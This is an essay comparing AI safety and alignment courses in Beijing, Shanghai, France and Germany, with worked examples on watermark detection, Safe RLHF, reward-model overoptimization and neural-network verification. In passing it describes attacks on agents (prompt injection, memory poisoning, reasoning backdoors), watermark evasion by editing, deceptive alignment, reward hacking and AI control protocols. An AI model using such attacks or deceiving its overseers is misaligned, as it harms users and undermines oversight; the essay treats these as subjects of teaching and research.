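Short texts are harder to judge. If 13 of 20 words are green, the share is still 65%, but z is only about 1.3, and an unwatermarked text would score at least as high about 13% of the time. Editing also weakens the signal. If someone replaces 60 of the 200 words at random, about 91 of the original green words remain and about 30 of the new words will be green by chance. That makes 121 green words, and z falls to about 3.0. The real drop would be larger, because each replaced word also changes the lists for the next word. The lecture lists resistance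 to such edits as one of the method's open challenges. The test also misses text from any model whose operator didn't add a watermark.

### Agents, and what the lecture leaves out

Agents take up 37 of the lecture's 93 slides, more than any other subject. The opening case is similar to the one about the leaked passport number, except that the agent is booking a flight and the attacker wants the user's email address and identity number.

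Wang and colleagues sort attacks by the part of the agent they target. An attacker can alter the agent's input, steer its reasoning, plant false records in its memory or trick it into using a harmful tool. Most of the defences are familiar from computer security. Developers can filter incoming text, check each action before it happens, give the agent only the permissions its task requires and separate the program that plans from the one that acts. They can also track whether untrusted data has influenced a risky action. According to the lecture, defences can conflict or make the agent less useful, and researchers still lack realistic tests for long tasks.

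The text of the slides does not mention models that deceive their developers, loss of control or scalable oversight. "Safety alignment" appears as one of three defences against jailbreaks, rather than as a problem of its own. The lecture warns that agents in open environments may set off unpredictable chains of behaviour, but it does not develop the point, and the attacks it then describes all have a human attacker.

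The closest it gets to deception is a backdoor attack that changes an agent's intermediate reasoning but may leave the final answer correct. A student who understands this attack already knows that a correct answer can come from a faulty process. An alignment course adds the question of whether ordinary training could produce something similar without an attacker.

Human oversight also appears, as advice that a person should confirm high-risk actions. This works for a flight booking, where the traveller can check the date and price, but less well for 10,000 lines of code, which call for scalable oversight.

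## Alignment courses in Beijing and Shanghai

Peking University has a course called Large Language Models and Alignment, taught by Yixin Zhu and Yaodong Yang, who works on reinforcement learning and value alignment. Zhu's course list, *Teaching*, lists it as an autumn course for upper-year undergraduates and graduate students, cross-listed at Tsinghua University. It gives the topics as "theory, algorithm, and hardware on LLM, accelerated computing, and more". This description doesn't mention alignment, which could fill most of the semester or only a few weeks. Zhu's course page, *Large Language Models and Alignment*, gives the title and three course codes but no credits, readings or marking scheme.

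The course probably ran in 2024. Liu Pengfei's opening lecture for a language model course at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, *引言* ("Introduction") (刘, 2025), lists Peking's "Alignment for LLMs" among Chinese courses from 2024, and this is very likely the same course. It is harder to tell whether it still runs. Zhu's entry for it dates from August 2024, while entries for some other courses date from 2025 and 2026, but the older date may only mean that nothing in the entry needed changing. Yang also teaches one week of a research course for the Tong Class, Peking's selective undergraduate AI programme. The dates on that course's timetable fit autumn 2026. Zhu lists the subject of Yang's week as multi-agent systems, and none of the other modules is on alignment.

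### A question from 1960

Several Chinese lectures on alignment introduce the problem through Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics. In a 1960 article in *Science*, Wiener warned people to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Yang's slide on this warning gets Wiener's first name wrong. Wang, Zi and Liu's *第9讲 对齐* (2026) ("Lecture 9: Alignment") opens with the same mistake, calling the warning "the question of Robert Wiener". This lecture is part of the natural language processing course whose safety lecture is mostly about attacks, so students on that course also study alignment as a separate subject.

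Wang and colleagues' slide leaves out half of Wiener's sentence, keeping his warning about goals but dropping the part about control. Wiener was writing about machines that act so fast, or so irrevocably, that people cannot step in before the damage is done. If people can always interrupt a machine, a wrong goal may do little harm beyond forcing a restart.

Wang and colleagues then divide alignment into intent, values and capability. For intent, a model asked for a story about protecting the environment should not write one about space travel. For values, a model asked about a personal relationship should encourage respect rather than hatred. For capability, a model that is good at programming should not help anyone write a computer virus. All three examples concern a chatbot's responses to requests.

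In a talk in Hong Kong in November 2024, Yang asked whether language models can truly be aligned, whether RLHF reliably converges, and whether alignment makes models safer at all, according to the abstract, *Safe and Value Alignment Towards Large AI Models* (Yang, 2024). A model aligned with one user can endanger everyone else, for example by helping that user make a nerve agent. This is one reason Yang's group separates being helpful from being harmless.

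### The RICE principles

The group calls the goals of alignment RICE, for robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) sets out these goals in a Chinese-language survey that students also read.

An AI agent that manages a hospital's drug orders is robust if it still orders sensibly during an epidemic or when a supplier sends it a misleading message. It is interpretable if the pharmacists can find out why it doubled an order, and controllable if they can cancel the order and switch the agent off. It is ethical if it respects social and moral norms, for instance by not cutting supplies to the patients who cost most to treat.

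RICE draws on all three framings of AI safety. Controllability is the principle closest to the worry about loss of control. RICE does not specify what to do when its principles conflict. For example, an agent that obeys every order from the hospital's manager is highly controllable, but the manager may order it to do something unethical.

Ji and colleagues divide alignment work into forward alignment (training a system to behave as intended) and backward alignment (checking the result and governing its use). They also justify this work by the risk of extinction from AI, a reason absent from most of the Chinese security teaching. Their abstract cites the 2023 statement in which hundreds of AI experts and public figures called reducing that risk a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

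### Safe RLHF

Raters in ordinary RLHF who choose between a more useful answer and a less dangerous one have to weigh the two qualities privately, and different raters weigh them differently. Dai and colleagues, a Peking team that included Yang, separated the two judgments in *Safe RLHF* (2023). Raters say which answer is more helpful and which is more harmful. The helpfulness judgments train the usual reward model, and the harmfulness judgments train a separate cost model.

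Comparisons alone show only how far apart two answers are. They cannot show whether both are acceptable. The raters therefore also label each answer harmful or harmless, and the cost model learns to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. With a zero point on the scale, developers can set a limit:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, R is the reward and C is the cost. E means the average over many prompts and answers, and d is the limit, which is zero in the simplest case. The standard way to solve such a problem is to combine the two parts into one expression, called the Lagrangian:

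L = E[R(x, y)] − λ(E[C(x, y)] − d), with λ ≥ 0

The number λ sets how heavily harm is penalized. Training adjusts the language model to raise L, and adjusts λ at the same time. When the average cost is over the limit, λ goes up and harmful answers lose more points. When the cost is under the limit, λ comes down.

Suppose someone asks how to unblock a drain, and the model has two answers. Answer A, which recommends a mixture of household chemicals that works quickly but gives off toxic gas, has a reward of 5 and a cost of 3. Answer B, which recommends a plunger, has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. Let p be the probability that the model gives answer A, and let the limit be zero.

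The average reward is 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p, so without the cost limit, the best p would be 1. The average cost is 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1, which stays within the limit only if p is at most 0.25. The best permitted policy gives answer A a quarter of the time, for an average reward of 2.75.

Adjusting the penalty weight λ gives the same result. With the harm penalty included, answer A is worth 5 − 3λ and answer B is worth 2 + λ. At λ = 0.5 they are worth 3.5 and 2.5, so the model favours A, the average harm exceeds the limit and λ rises. At λ = 1 they are worth 2 and 3, so the model favours B and λ falls. At λ = 0.75 both are worth 2.75. In an example this simple, the model could swing back and forth around that value. Real training also penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point, which smooths the changes.

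It is easier for a developer to choose a tolerable level of harm and let training determine the penalty than to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward throughout training. Nobody knows in advance that 0.75 is the right penalty, and a fixed penalty of 0.5 would have produced answer A every time.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of the method to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. On their own test questions, the share of harmful answers fell from about 53% to about 2.5%, and the answers became more helpful. This is a large improvement, but the model had little safety training to begin with.

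### What an average can hide

The drain example shows the method's main weakness. A model that recommends toxic gas to one person in four satisfies the constraint, because its harmless answers offset the harmful ones. Answers to different questions can also offset each other. If the model always gives answer A about drains, at a cost of 3, and always gives an extremely safe answer about watering tomatoes, at a cost of −3, the average cost is zero, which satisfies the constraint.

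Peng and colleagues (2024) identified this problem in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Their method penalises violations on each prompt separately, so a safe answer about tomatoes can no longer offset an unsafe one about the drain. Lowering the limit is a cruder remedy. A limit of −1 would rule out answer A in the example with one question, but across thousands of questions it would also push the model towards refusing harmless requests.

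Further training can also undo the result. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Yang's group found that a little more training tends to move models back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training. The tendency was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data. Wang and colleagues also warn in their alignment lecture that a very small change in training can open a security hole. For a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain, this is probably a more serious limit than the averaging.

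Safety training on a chatbot's text may also fail to carry over to an agent's actions. *大模型智能体的行为安全探索* ("Exploring the Behavioural Safety of Large-Model Agents"), a research talk by Zhang Zhuosheng (张) from Shanghai Jiao Tong, describes a test in which models read records of agents' actions and judge whether they were risky. GPT-4, then the best model, scored 72.52%. Llama-2, which had safety training, did no better than Vicuna or Mistral models of the same size. The scores are now out of date, but the Llama-2 comparison is directly relevant to Yang's third question.

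### Two courses taught in English

The Beijing Institute of Mathematical Sciences and Applications (BIMSA) held a short course in April 2025 for graduate students and technical professionals. Alexey Zaytsev taught it in English over five morning sessions totaling about 12 hours. The outline in BIMSA's *Safety of Large Language Models* (2025) begins with two lectures on how language models work and how developers train them, followed by one on hallucination and one on attacks, including poisoned data.

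The detailed outline lists alignment as the topic of the fifth lecture, but the short list on the same page gives alternatives to the transformer, the standard design for language models. Tsinghua University's *Safety of Large Language Models* (2025), a notice from its Qiuzhen College, has only the short list. It mentions alignment in the introduction but not in any of the lecture titles.

If Zaytsev followed the detailed outline, the alignment lecture covered RLHF and Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Anthropic's original version relied on human judgments of helpfulness but not of harm, although BIMSA describes the method as working "without human labels".

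NYU Shanghai's course, Human-AI Alignment, is a full semester long and also in English. Hua Shen, the computer scientist who taught it in autumn 2025, treats alignment as a two-way process in which developers fit AI systems to people's values and people learn to understand, question and work with the systems. With a program that reads X-rays, for example, developers would teach it which mistakes doctors consider worst, and doctors would learn when to distrust it.

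In the slides for the first class of *Human-AI Alignment*, Shen (2025) complains that human feedback usually amounts to rating and ranking, and that work on responsible AI involves few people from outside. The coursework responds to these criticisms. In one assignment, students adjust a language model using data about human values, with RLHF as an optional extra. In the other, they build an interface that collects people's values and a server that uses them to customise a model. Each assignment is worth 10% of the marks, a project by one or two students 50%, paper presentations 20%, and participation 10%.

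Shen opens with car crashes, misinformation and stereotyped images as examples of misalignment, which would also suit a responsibility course. "Risks, Trust and Safety" is the last of eight topics in the plan. The course is closer to human-computer interaction than to the Peking research, although both have "alignment" in the title.

### Shanghai Jiao Tong and the new centres

Liu Pengfei estimates that Chinese universities started about 20 courses on large models in 2024. The examples listed from Peking, Zhejiang and Fudan are mostly general courses, and only the Peking one has alignment in its name. The list stops in early 2025, so it leaves out any courses that Fudan, Tsinghua or Renmin may have started since. Liu's own course, CS2916, includes safety and alignment among its learning goals. Its two assignments are to build a reasoning model and to work on an open technical problem, and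 a student could complete the first without working on safety.

Yan Hongxiu, a philosopher of technology, gives the course's lecture on the subject. Yan's undated slides, *Alignment and AI Safety*, cover RICE but focus more on whether people are becoming parts of a machine. Yan asks "who is aligning whom?", a question that would also fit Shen's course, and urges students to take seriously the view that value alignment is useless. In the last slides, Yan asks students whether they are ready to be a node.

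Peking University's safety research has also spread to Shanghai. Peking University International S&T Innovation Center's *LLM Safety Alignment Center* describes a project built on RICE and Safe RLHF, with Yang as chief scientist. The description covers research, and the Innovation Center also lists uses in finance, but neither mentions teaching. For now, Yang seems to be the link between this centre and teaching.

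### Deception and loss of control

Safe RLHF would not catch a deceptive model. Its cost model scores answers produced during training, so a model that behaved well in training and badly elsewhere would still satisfy the constraint. A course could use this gap to introduce deception, but the public outlines devote little space to it. BIMSA's outline ends with scalable oversight and interpretability as research directions, and Shen suggests oversight as one possible project.

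Yan comes closer. One slide lists deception, without explanation, next to hallucination and jailbreaks. Another includes a question from an Alibaba project known as "100 bottles of poison for AI", which asks a model what it would do if human society had become hostile to the survival of AI. The question would work well in a class, though a model's reply shows only what it says it would do. Yan also covers the computer scientist Arthur Samuel's reply to Wiener, also from 1960. Samuel denied that machines could have a will of their own or surpass human intelligence. The two articles would give students both sides of an argument about control.

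Controllability is one of the four principles at Peking, but without a syllabus, outsiders can't tell how much class time it gets. In *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (2025), Yang's group trained models to monitor their own reasoning for deception as they produce it. That paper came out after the autumn 2024 course.

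## France: a course built outside the faculty that gained university credit

The Turing Seminar is a French master's course on the safety of general-purpose AI, such as large language models. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and colleagues created it at EffiSciences, a non-profit association that started in January 2022 to steer French scientists towards AI safety, biological risks and climate change. By mid-2023 they had taught it for credit at two of the country's most selective schools.

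Both schools are called École normale supérieure (ENS). ENS Ulm is in central Paris and belongs to Université PSL. ENS Paris-Saclay is a separate school south of the city, and its mathematics department runs the MVA (Mathématiques, Vision, Apprentissage), a research programme for the second year of a master's degree. Université Paris-Saclay's *M2 Mathematics, Vision, Learning* lists the MVA's capacity as 180 students.

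### The first version

The early seminar had ten two-hour sessions and about 1,001 slides, according to *Introducing EffiSciences AI Safety Unit*, by Dana, Segerie and Berthet. Segerie, the main teacher, adapted the slides from an existing reading curriculum on the safety of artificial general intelligence. The seminar started with what current AI systems could do, then covered how such systems might cause serious harm, and ended with interpretability, first in image models and then in transformers. Some sessions included a ten-minute student discussion, and each part of a lesson ended with exercises.

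Image models are a natural place to begin interpretability because students can see the results. In one standard technique, a researcher picks a unit inside the model, starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to make the unit respond more strongly. If the image fills with something like fur, the unit probably responds to fur. The calculation resembles the one used to create adversarial examples, but the aim is to understand the model rather than fool it.

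Dana and colleagues count 40 students across three courses, at the MVA, ENS Paris-Saclay and ENS Ulm. These were two institutions, since ENS Paris-Saclay runs the MVA, though the paper describes them as three top universities. Five of the 40 students wanted to keep learning about AI safety, and two were going to teach the course the following year.

The organisers acknowledged that the seminar had not been an efficient way to draw people into the field, partly because many of the best students wanted internships in France and could not find any in AI safety. They thought it worth continuing mainly because it gave them credibility with the universities.

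### How an outside course earns credit

The French state accredits degree programmes, not individual courses, for several years at a time. An "accredited course" is therefore one that counts towards an accredited degree, and an association that wants to teach one needs a programme that will host it. Dana and colleagues suggest that groups with a capable teacher start by sending a couple of emails.

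If the programme's directors are interested, they have to fit the course into the degree by settling its title, hours, language, semester and credits. The MVA lists the Turing Seminar as an "Opening" module, a label it also gives to courses on AI regulation and on AI and the environment. These modules seem meant to broaden a mathematical degree, which makes it easier to add an outside course there than among the core courses.

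Someone then has to be responsible to the programme for the syllabus and the marks. That person is often a permanent member of staff, but outside lecturers, usually paid by the hour, can do much of the teaching. French master's programmes regularly bring in such lecturers from companies and public research bodies.

The lecturers set and grade the work, and the programme's examination board awards the credits. Université Paris-Saclay's *M2 Mathématiques, Vision, Apprentissage* classes the Turing Seminar's assessment as *évaluation continue non intégrale*, which means that continuous assessment need not account for the whole mark. A course on the theory of deep learning has the same classification and bases 90% of its mark on a final exam, so the classification doesn't show whether Turing Seminar students write a report, sit a test or do both.

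### The course in 2026–27

The seminar is on the MVA's programme for students who applied in May and June 2026. It is now called *Séminaire Turing – Sûreté et interprétabilité des IA à usage général* ("Turing Seminar: Safety and Interpretability of General-Purpose AI"). Université Paris-Saclay lists it as a first-semester course in French, with 12 hours of lectures and 2.5 European credits. The entry shows that the university planned the course for autumn 2026, but it doesn't include a lecturer's name or a timetable.

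At 25 to 30 hours of work per credit, the course should take a student 62 to 75 hours, at least 50 of them outside lectures. It carries half the credit of most MVA courses, which are worth five credits, and makes up about 4% of a year's work. Its teaching time appears to have fallen, since the earlier ten two-hour sessions would have taken 20 hours. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because the older one included exercises and discussion, while the new one covers only lectures.

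The course at ENS Ulm is harder to date. Segerie's organisation still described it as running in late 2024. Segerie's biography for a Paris seminar series, ai-phi's *Are We Losing Control?* (2026), mentions only a course "at ENS", which could mean either school. The evidence for 2026–27 therefore covers only the MVA course.

### CeSIA and the bootcamps

In March 2024 the people behind the seminar set up a separate organisation, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), or French Center for AI Safety, whose executive director is Segerie. At its public launch, CeSIA had eight employees and worked on policy, technical research and public outreach as well as teaching. It was also turning the seminar into a textbook, the AI Safety Atlas, and had posted recordings of the course in French on YouTube.

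CeSIA also offers teaching that carries no university credit. In October 2024, it gave a free two-hour tutorial at Sorbonne Université, aimed mainly at young researchers. The tutorial covered human-level AI and when it might arrive, the risks, possible solutions, and governance. The first two topics match the opening of the Turing Seminar, but the tutorial had only half an hour for all the solutions, both technical and political.

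ML4Good, a ten-day bootcamp that EffiSciences created alongside the seminar, has spread much further. In the original format, two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees stay in a rented house in the countryside. For the first few days, the trainees program for about seven hours a day, starting with the basics of PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, and working up to building a transformer from scratch. They spend the evenings on talks and readings about AI safety, and the last days on small projects.

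The first two bootcamps had 36 participants, and Dana and colleagues report that 16 became highly involved in AI safety. At about €900 per participant, that is roughly €2,000 for each highly involved person. The seminar's results look weak by comparison, but the bootcamp selected people motivated enough to give up ten days, while the seminar's students needed credits and may only have been curious. In both cases, the organisers counted the outcomes themselves.

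Groups in Switzerland and Germany soon ran their own versions of the ML4Good camp with help from EffiSciences. The ninth camp was held in Brazil in July 2024, and CeSIA credits it with starting or reviving four AI safety groups in Latin America. The European Commission's Erasmus+ programme paid for some of the camps. A new organisation took over ML4Good and planned to run ten camps a year. CeSIA counted about a dozen copies of the camp in late 2024, and ai-phi counted 15 in February 2026. If both counts were current, growth was well below the planned ten a year.

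A bootcamp is easier to copy than a credit course because an organiser in another country can reuse the notebooks, bring in the same teachers and rent a house without asking a university to change its degree. But no examination board checks what the participants learned.

### Was it the first, and the only one?

The organisers' claims have varied. In 2023, Dana and colleagues called EffiSciences the only group to have taught academic courses on these topics in France. In its launch announcement, CeSIA called its courses "the only and first accredited AI Safety courses in France" and asked in a footnote whether the same was true of the European Union. Later in the announcement, it narrowed the claim to the safety of general-purpose AI and asked whether the course was the first in continental Europe. The 2026 biography calls Segerie's course the first of its kind in the EU, without a question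 mark.

The broad claim about France is hard to defend. In 2024–25 the engineering school CentraleSupélec offered *Sécurité de l'IA*, a course with 15 hours of class time, on its Rennes campus. The school describes it as an introduction to using AI in cybersecurity and to attacks on AI systems, especially neural networks. That makes it an AI security course, much like the teaching at Zhejiang University. It counts against the claim only if one treats AI security as part of AI safety.

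The two courses' titles reverse the usual French terms. CeSIA explains that "safety" is usually *sécurité* and "security" is usually *sûreté*, but CentraleSupélec's *sécurité* course is about attackers, and the Turing Seminar, which CeSIA presents as a safety course, has *sûreté* in its title.

The MVA's Responsible Machine Learning course, also worth 2.5 credits, covers the technical and legal sides of fairness, accountability, transparency and human agency. Segerie has helped assess students' technical AI safety projects on that course, so some MVA students earned credit for safety work outside the Turing Seminar. Regulating AI, another 2.5-credit module, covers the EU's AI law and includes a session on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many products are built on.

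The same university's master's programme in artificial intelligence includes a course called Trustworthy AI. According to Université Paris-Saclay's *Classes (from 2026–27)*, the course covers bias, privacy, explainability and reliability, and continuous assessment counts for 70% of the mark and a project for 30%. The instructor, Adrian Popescu, has an email address at the CEA, a public research organisation, so this course may also rely on an outside expert.

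None of these courses contradicts the narrower claim. They concern attacks, fairness or law, and their descriptions don't mention the possibility that a general-purpose system could escape human control. A new MVA course, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2026), comes closest. It has a session called "Post-training and alignment" scheduled for 12 November, with a different lecturer, Nathanaël Fijalkow. The course isn't a safety course on the strength of one session, but MVA students can now learn about alignment without going through CeSIA.

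CeSIA's narrower claim about France was therefore probably right at the time. The European claim is much less certain. Checking it would require finding the starting dates of similar courses in 26 other countries and deciding how much of a course has to be about general-purpose AI. The MVA's current list shows that the seminar carries credit, but not when it first did.

### A whole degree at PSL

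Université PSL instead offers a two-year master's degree in AI and Society, taught in English, which admitted its first students in September 2025. It opened with 50 places and has a target of 80, according to PSL's *First academic year at the Paris School of AI*. The degree belongs to a new school that PSL created under a €75 million programme, part of the state investment plan France 2030.

Students study machine learning and data science alongside ethics, law, economics, political science and philosophy. In the second year they specialise either in the governance and social impact of AI or in computational social science, which uses data and computer models to study society. Four academics direct the degree, according to *PSL Master in Artificial Intelligence & Society* (2025), a page by one of them. One of the four is from ENS Ulm, which took in the Turing Seminar and so also has a part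 in this larger programme.

If a city wanted a chatbot to advise people on housing benefit, a PSL graduate should be able to ask who is liable for bad advice, whether claimants can appeal, and whether errors mostly affect people who write poor French. A student from the Turing Seminar would be more likely to ask whether training on human ratings has taught the chatbot to tell claimants what they want to hear, and whether examining the model's internals would reveal this. The city would need answers to both kinds of question. However, the two-year PSL master's is worth 120 credits, 48 times as many as the seminar, and its public description does not mention alignment.

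### Outside experts and their views

Outside teachers let the MVA offer a subject without first hiring someone to teach it. The Turing Seminar needed a teacher, a room and a place on a list, whereas the PSL degree required a new school and state funding. CeSIA's staff can also teach from their own work, and a lecturer who has run a test can explain its weaknesses better than one who has only read about it. For example, the staff have built a test of programs meant to detect jailbreaks. CeSIA reports that every program tested missed most jailbreaks on at least one dataset.

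But CeSIA also campaigns. In its July 2026 newsletter, *Attachez vos ceintures* ("Fasten your seatbelts"), it complains that a pressure cooker needs independent certification in Europe while an AI model does not. The newsletter also publicises CeSIA's contribution to a model treaty that would ban some uses of AI worldwide, and an open letter urging the European Commission to enforce its AI rules. These positions are reasonable, and well-known researchers share them, but a student might still find it awkward to argue against them in an essay that CeSIA's staff will mark.

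Open models illustrate the problem. CeSIA worries that France's support for freely downloadable AI makes misuse easier and control harder. A supporter of open models could reply that interpretability, which takes up the end of the seminar, depends on access to a model's internals, which most students get only from downloadable models. A course on AI safety should teach both arguments, regardless of who employs the lecturer.

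The organisers' measure of success worries me less for its politics than for its effect on teaching.

EffiSciences judged its programmes by how many people went on to work on AI safety, and Dana and colleagues advise other groups to concentrate on a very small number of exceptionally bright or motivated people. This makes sense for recruitment, but a university lecturer also has a duty to the student who takes the course for 2.5 credits, passes and then works on medical images. The number of career changes does not measure what that student learned.

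Some evidence suggests that the seminar does more than promote its organisers' field. According to ai-phi, Segerie has published criticism of both RLHF and interpretability research, and so is unlikely to present either as a solution. Courses run by permanent staff can also lean towards their teachers' interests, as the Zhejiang unit did with its robot slides.

The course's dependence on a few people may be the more practical risk. Segerie made the original slides and now also runs an organisation and an international campaign. The recordings, the textbook and the former students who became teachers make the course easier to hand over. The MVA could reduce the risk further by having one of its own academics set part of the assessment. That part could include a question on which a student could get full marks for arguing that loss of control is unlikely.

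## Germany and other continental European countries: courses run by machine learning faculty

Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping designed an AI safety course at Tübingen, in south-western Germany, and scheduled it for the summer semester of 2026. All three already worked in the city, whereas the organisers of the Turing Seminar had to find a university to host it.

### Lectures and exercises in Tübingen

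Abdelnabi and colleagues scheduled the course on Mondays, with exercises from ten to twelve followed immediately by the lecture. After accounting for a public holiday in May, the semester had room for 14 lectures and 13 exercise sessions. The university expects students to spend 60 hours in class and 120 studying on their own, and assesses them through a project and a closed-book exam.

The module description for Abdelnabi and colleagues' course begins with ways language models and agents fail, namely adversarial examples, jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination. It then turns to alignment, covering scalable oversight, emergent misalignment and AI control. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly in unrelated conversations. AI control means getting useful work from a model that may be trying to cause harm,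 for example by having a weaker but more trusted model check its code. Students also practise interpretability, model testing, watermarking and the detection of AI-written text, and they learn about copyright and predicting what future models will be able to do.

Much of the list comes from the lecturers' own research. According to Sahar Abdelnabi's website, a 2023 paper that Abdelnabi co-wrote was the first to identify and name indirect prompt injection, the attack in the case of the leaked passport number. Abdelnabi also worked on watermarks for generated text as early as 2020. Andriushchenko's group studies the alignment of autonomous agents.

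The course may still depend on a few people. Abdelnabi's main post is at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a research institute, with a second affiliation at a Max Planck institute, according to *Sahar Abdelnabi starts her position as new group leader* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems). The module description names a different person, Pons-Moll, along with "changing lecturers". It lists the course as irregular and gives no future date.

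Tübingen had tried the format before in a course on trustworthy machine learning, where the STAI group (2023) combined lectures with programming exercises and a two-hour exam. The course began with models that fail on data unlike their training data, a problem closer to reliability engineering than to alignment.

### A paper seminar at Saarland

Saarland University, in Saarbrücken, taught similar material in winter 2025–26 without regular lectures. Du (2025) scheduled 13 weekly sessions for *LLM safety*, led the first two, and had students lead the other eleven. In each student-led session, one or two students presented one or two papers for 45 to 60 minutes, and the group then discussed them for 30 to 45 minutes.

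The programme started with privacy, including how to extract personal data from a model and how to make a model "unlearn" something. It then covered interpretability, watermarking, RLHF, reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the developers wanted), prompt injection and model testing. The prompt injection reading was the paper Abdelnabi co-wrote. The European and Chinese courses overlap more than their titles suggest. Students read the same watermarking paper that Wang and colleagues teach in Beijing, and the suggested readings included Peking's Safe RLHF paper.

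Du grouped emergent misalignment with attacks. A malicious developer could cause it on purpose, but an honest one could also cause it by accident with careless training data. The course has no separate sessions on scalable oversight or loss of control.

Students could take the seminar for four or seven credits. In the four-credit version, the presentation counted for 60% of the mark and participation for 40%. In the seven-credit version, students also wrote a paper of up to ten pages, which could be a survey or a small experiment and counted for half the mark. Du graded participation at every session, giving no points to students who did not engage, one point for a question or comment, and two for a good one.

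### What exercises teach, and what papers teach

The paper for the reward hacking session, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, would suit either kind of course. It examines what happens when a model is optimized too strongly against a reward model. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for them, and a smaller reward model was trained on its judgments.

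In one version of the experiment, a language model writes n answers and keeps the one that the small reward model likes best. As n grows, the small model's score keeps rising, but the gold score rises and then falls. The authors fitted the gold score with this formula:

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The constant α reflects how well the small reward model works at first, and β reflects how quickly it becomes unreliable as answers are optimized more strongly against it.

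As an exercise, students could find the n that maximizes R. The slope of R is α − 2βd, so R peaks at d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to n of about 1,400 answers.

| Answers to choose from | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.02 |

Choosing from 1,400 answers is only slightly better than choosing from 100, and choosing from a million is worse than choosing from 100. A student who works this out will probably remember it better than one who watches someone else present the graph. The exercise also shows which students only thought they understood.

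But students doing the exercise accept the experiment's design as given. In a seminar, they can ask whether a gold reward model is a fair substitute for people, who get tired, contradict themselves and may be fooled by the same tricks as the small model. Du asked presenters to judge whether a paper's evidence supports its claims, which matters because many of the readings in this field are only two or three years old and some will turn out to be wrong.

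The seminar's weakness is coverage. A student on the four-credit version could do very well by preparing one topic thoroughly and asking decent questions about the rest. Tübingen's exam can test any topic on the course and shows what students know without help, whereas Du allowed AI tools for the term paper if students documented their use. Because of current coding agents, a good small experiment is weaker evidence of a student's ability than it was a few years ago.

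Florian Mai's course list, *teaching*, includes AI Alignment, a course at the University of Bonn in winter 2025–26. Students discussed weekly readings, then carried out a technical project and wrote a six-page report. The previous summer, Mai taught a smaller seminar on the ethics of artificial general intelligence, covering control, systemic risks and policy.

Two other German seminars had limited places. The University of Freiburg's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* covered Dan Hendrycks's textbook of the same name, one chapter per session. It had more applicants than places, and the organisers invited students to email them explaining why a place mattered. RWTH Aachen's *Safety in AI Seminar* (2025) was limited to 20 students, who worked in pairs on subjects such as robustness and explainability.

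### Proving that an attack will fail

ETH Zurich teaches the most mathematical of the well-documented courses. Its autumn 2025 course on trustworthy AI spent about five weeks on attacks on neural networks and on certification, which means proving that no attack of a given size can succeed. It then covered privacy, watermarks and the testing of language models. The 2024 schedule included two weeks on fairness, which the 2025 schedule left out.

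ETH sets weekly exercises and tells students that the exam will resemble them. The exercise sheets are behind a university login, but the basic problem is standard. A University of Pennsylvania lecture presents it using a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. The student must prove that one output exceeds the other for every input in a given range, or find a counterexample.

Take an image of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, both 0.5. An attacker can change each by up to 0.1, so each may lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The network computes:

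h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

cat = h₁ − 0.65

dog = h₂

The network gives the original image a cat score of 0.35 and a dog score of 0, so it classifies the image as a cat. Can the attacker change that?

The simplest method, called Box, tracks the lowest and highest value of each number separately. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so the cat score lies between 0.15 and 0.55. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the dog score lies between 0 and 0.2. Box cannot prove that the cat score is always higher, because the lowest cat score is below the highest dog score. However, these two scores cannot occur together, since the first requires x₁ to be 0.4 and the second requires it to be 0.6.

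DeepPoly, which researchers at ETH developed, keeps track of how each number depends on the pixels. Over this range, h₂ is never above the straight line 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1. Therefore:

cat − dog ≥ (x₁ + x₂ − 0.65) − (0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1) = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.75

The right-hand side is smallest when both pixels are 0.4, where it equals 0.05. This is above zero, so the attack must fail.

The bound is still conservative. If the network subtracted 0.75 from h₁ instead of 0.65, DeepPoly would give a bound of −0.05, which would not prove the network safe. The student could then split the problem into two cases. When x₁ is at least x₂, the gap between the scores is 2x₂ − 0.75, and otherwise it is x₁ + x₂ − 0.75. Both are at least 0.05, so the network is safe. Splitting is exact but can take a lot of computation, because each hidden unit that might be on or off doubles the number of cases. With 50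 such units there are about a thousand trillion cases. Branch and bound, another topic on the ETH course, splits only the cases that the faster method has failed to settle.

Such a proof covers one image and one size of change. It would not help much with a chatbot, because nobody can express all harmful requests as a range of numbers. ETH's separate lecture on attacks against language models therefore has to rely more on testing.

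TU Graz's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in Austria, also teaches verification and extends formal guarantees to systems that take actions. In shielded reinforcement learning, a program called a shield uses a model of the environment to check the system's possible actions and block any that could lead to an unsafe state. The guarantee depends on how accurate and complete that model is, so a warehouse robot's shield does not protect a visitor whom the model leaves out.

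### Control and society in Czech courses

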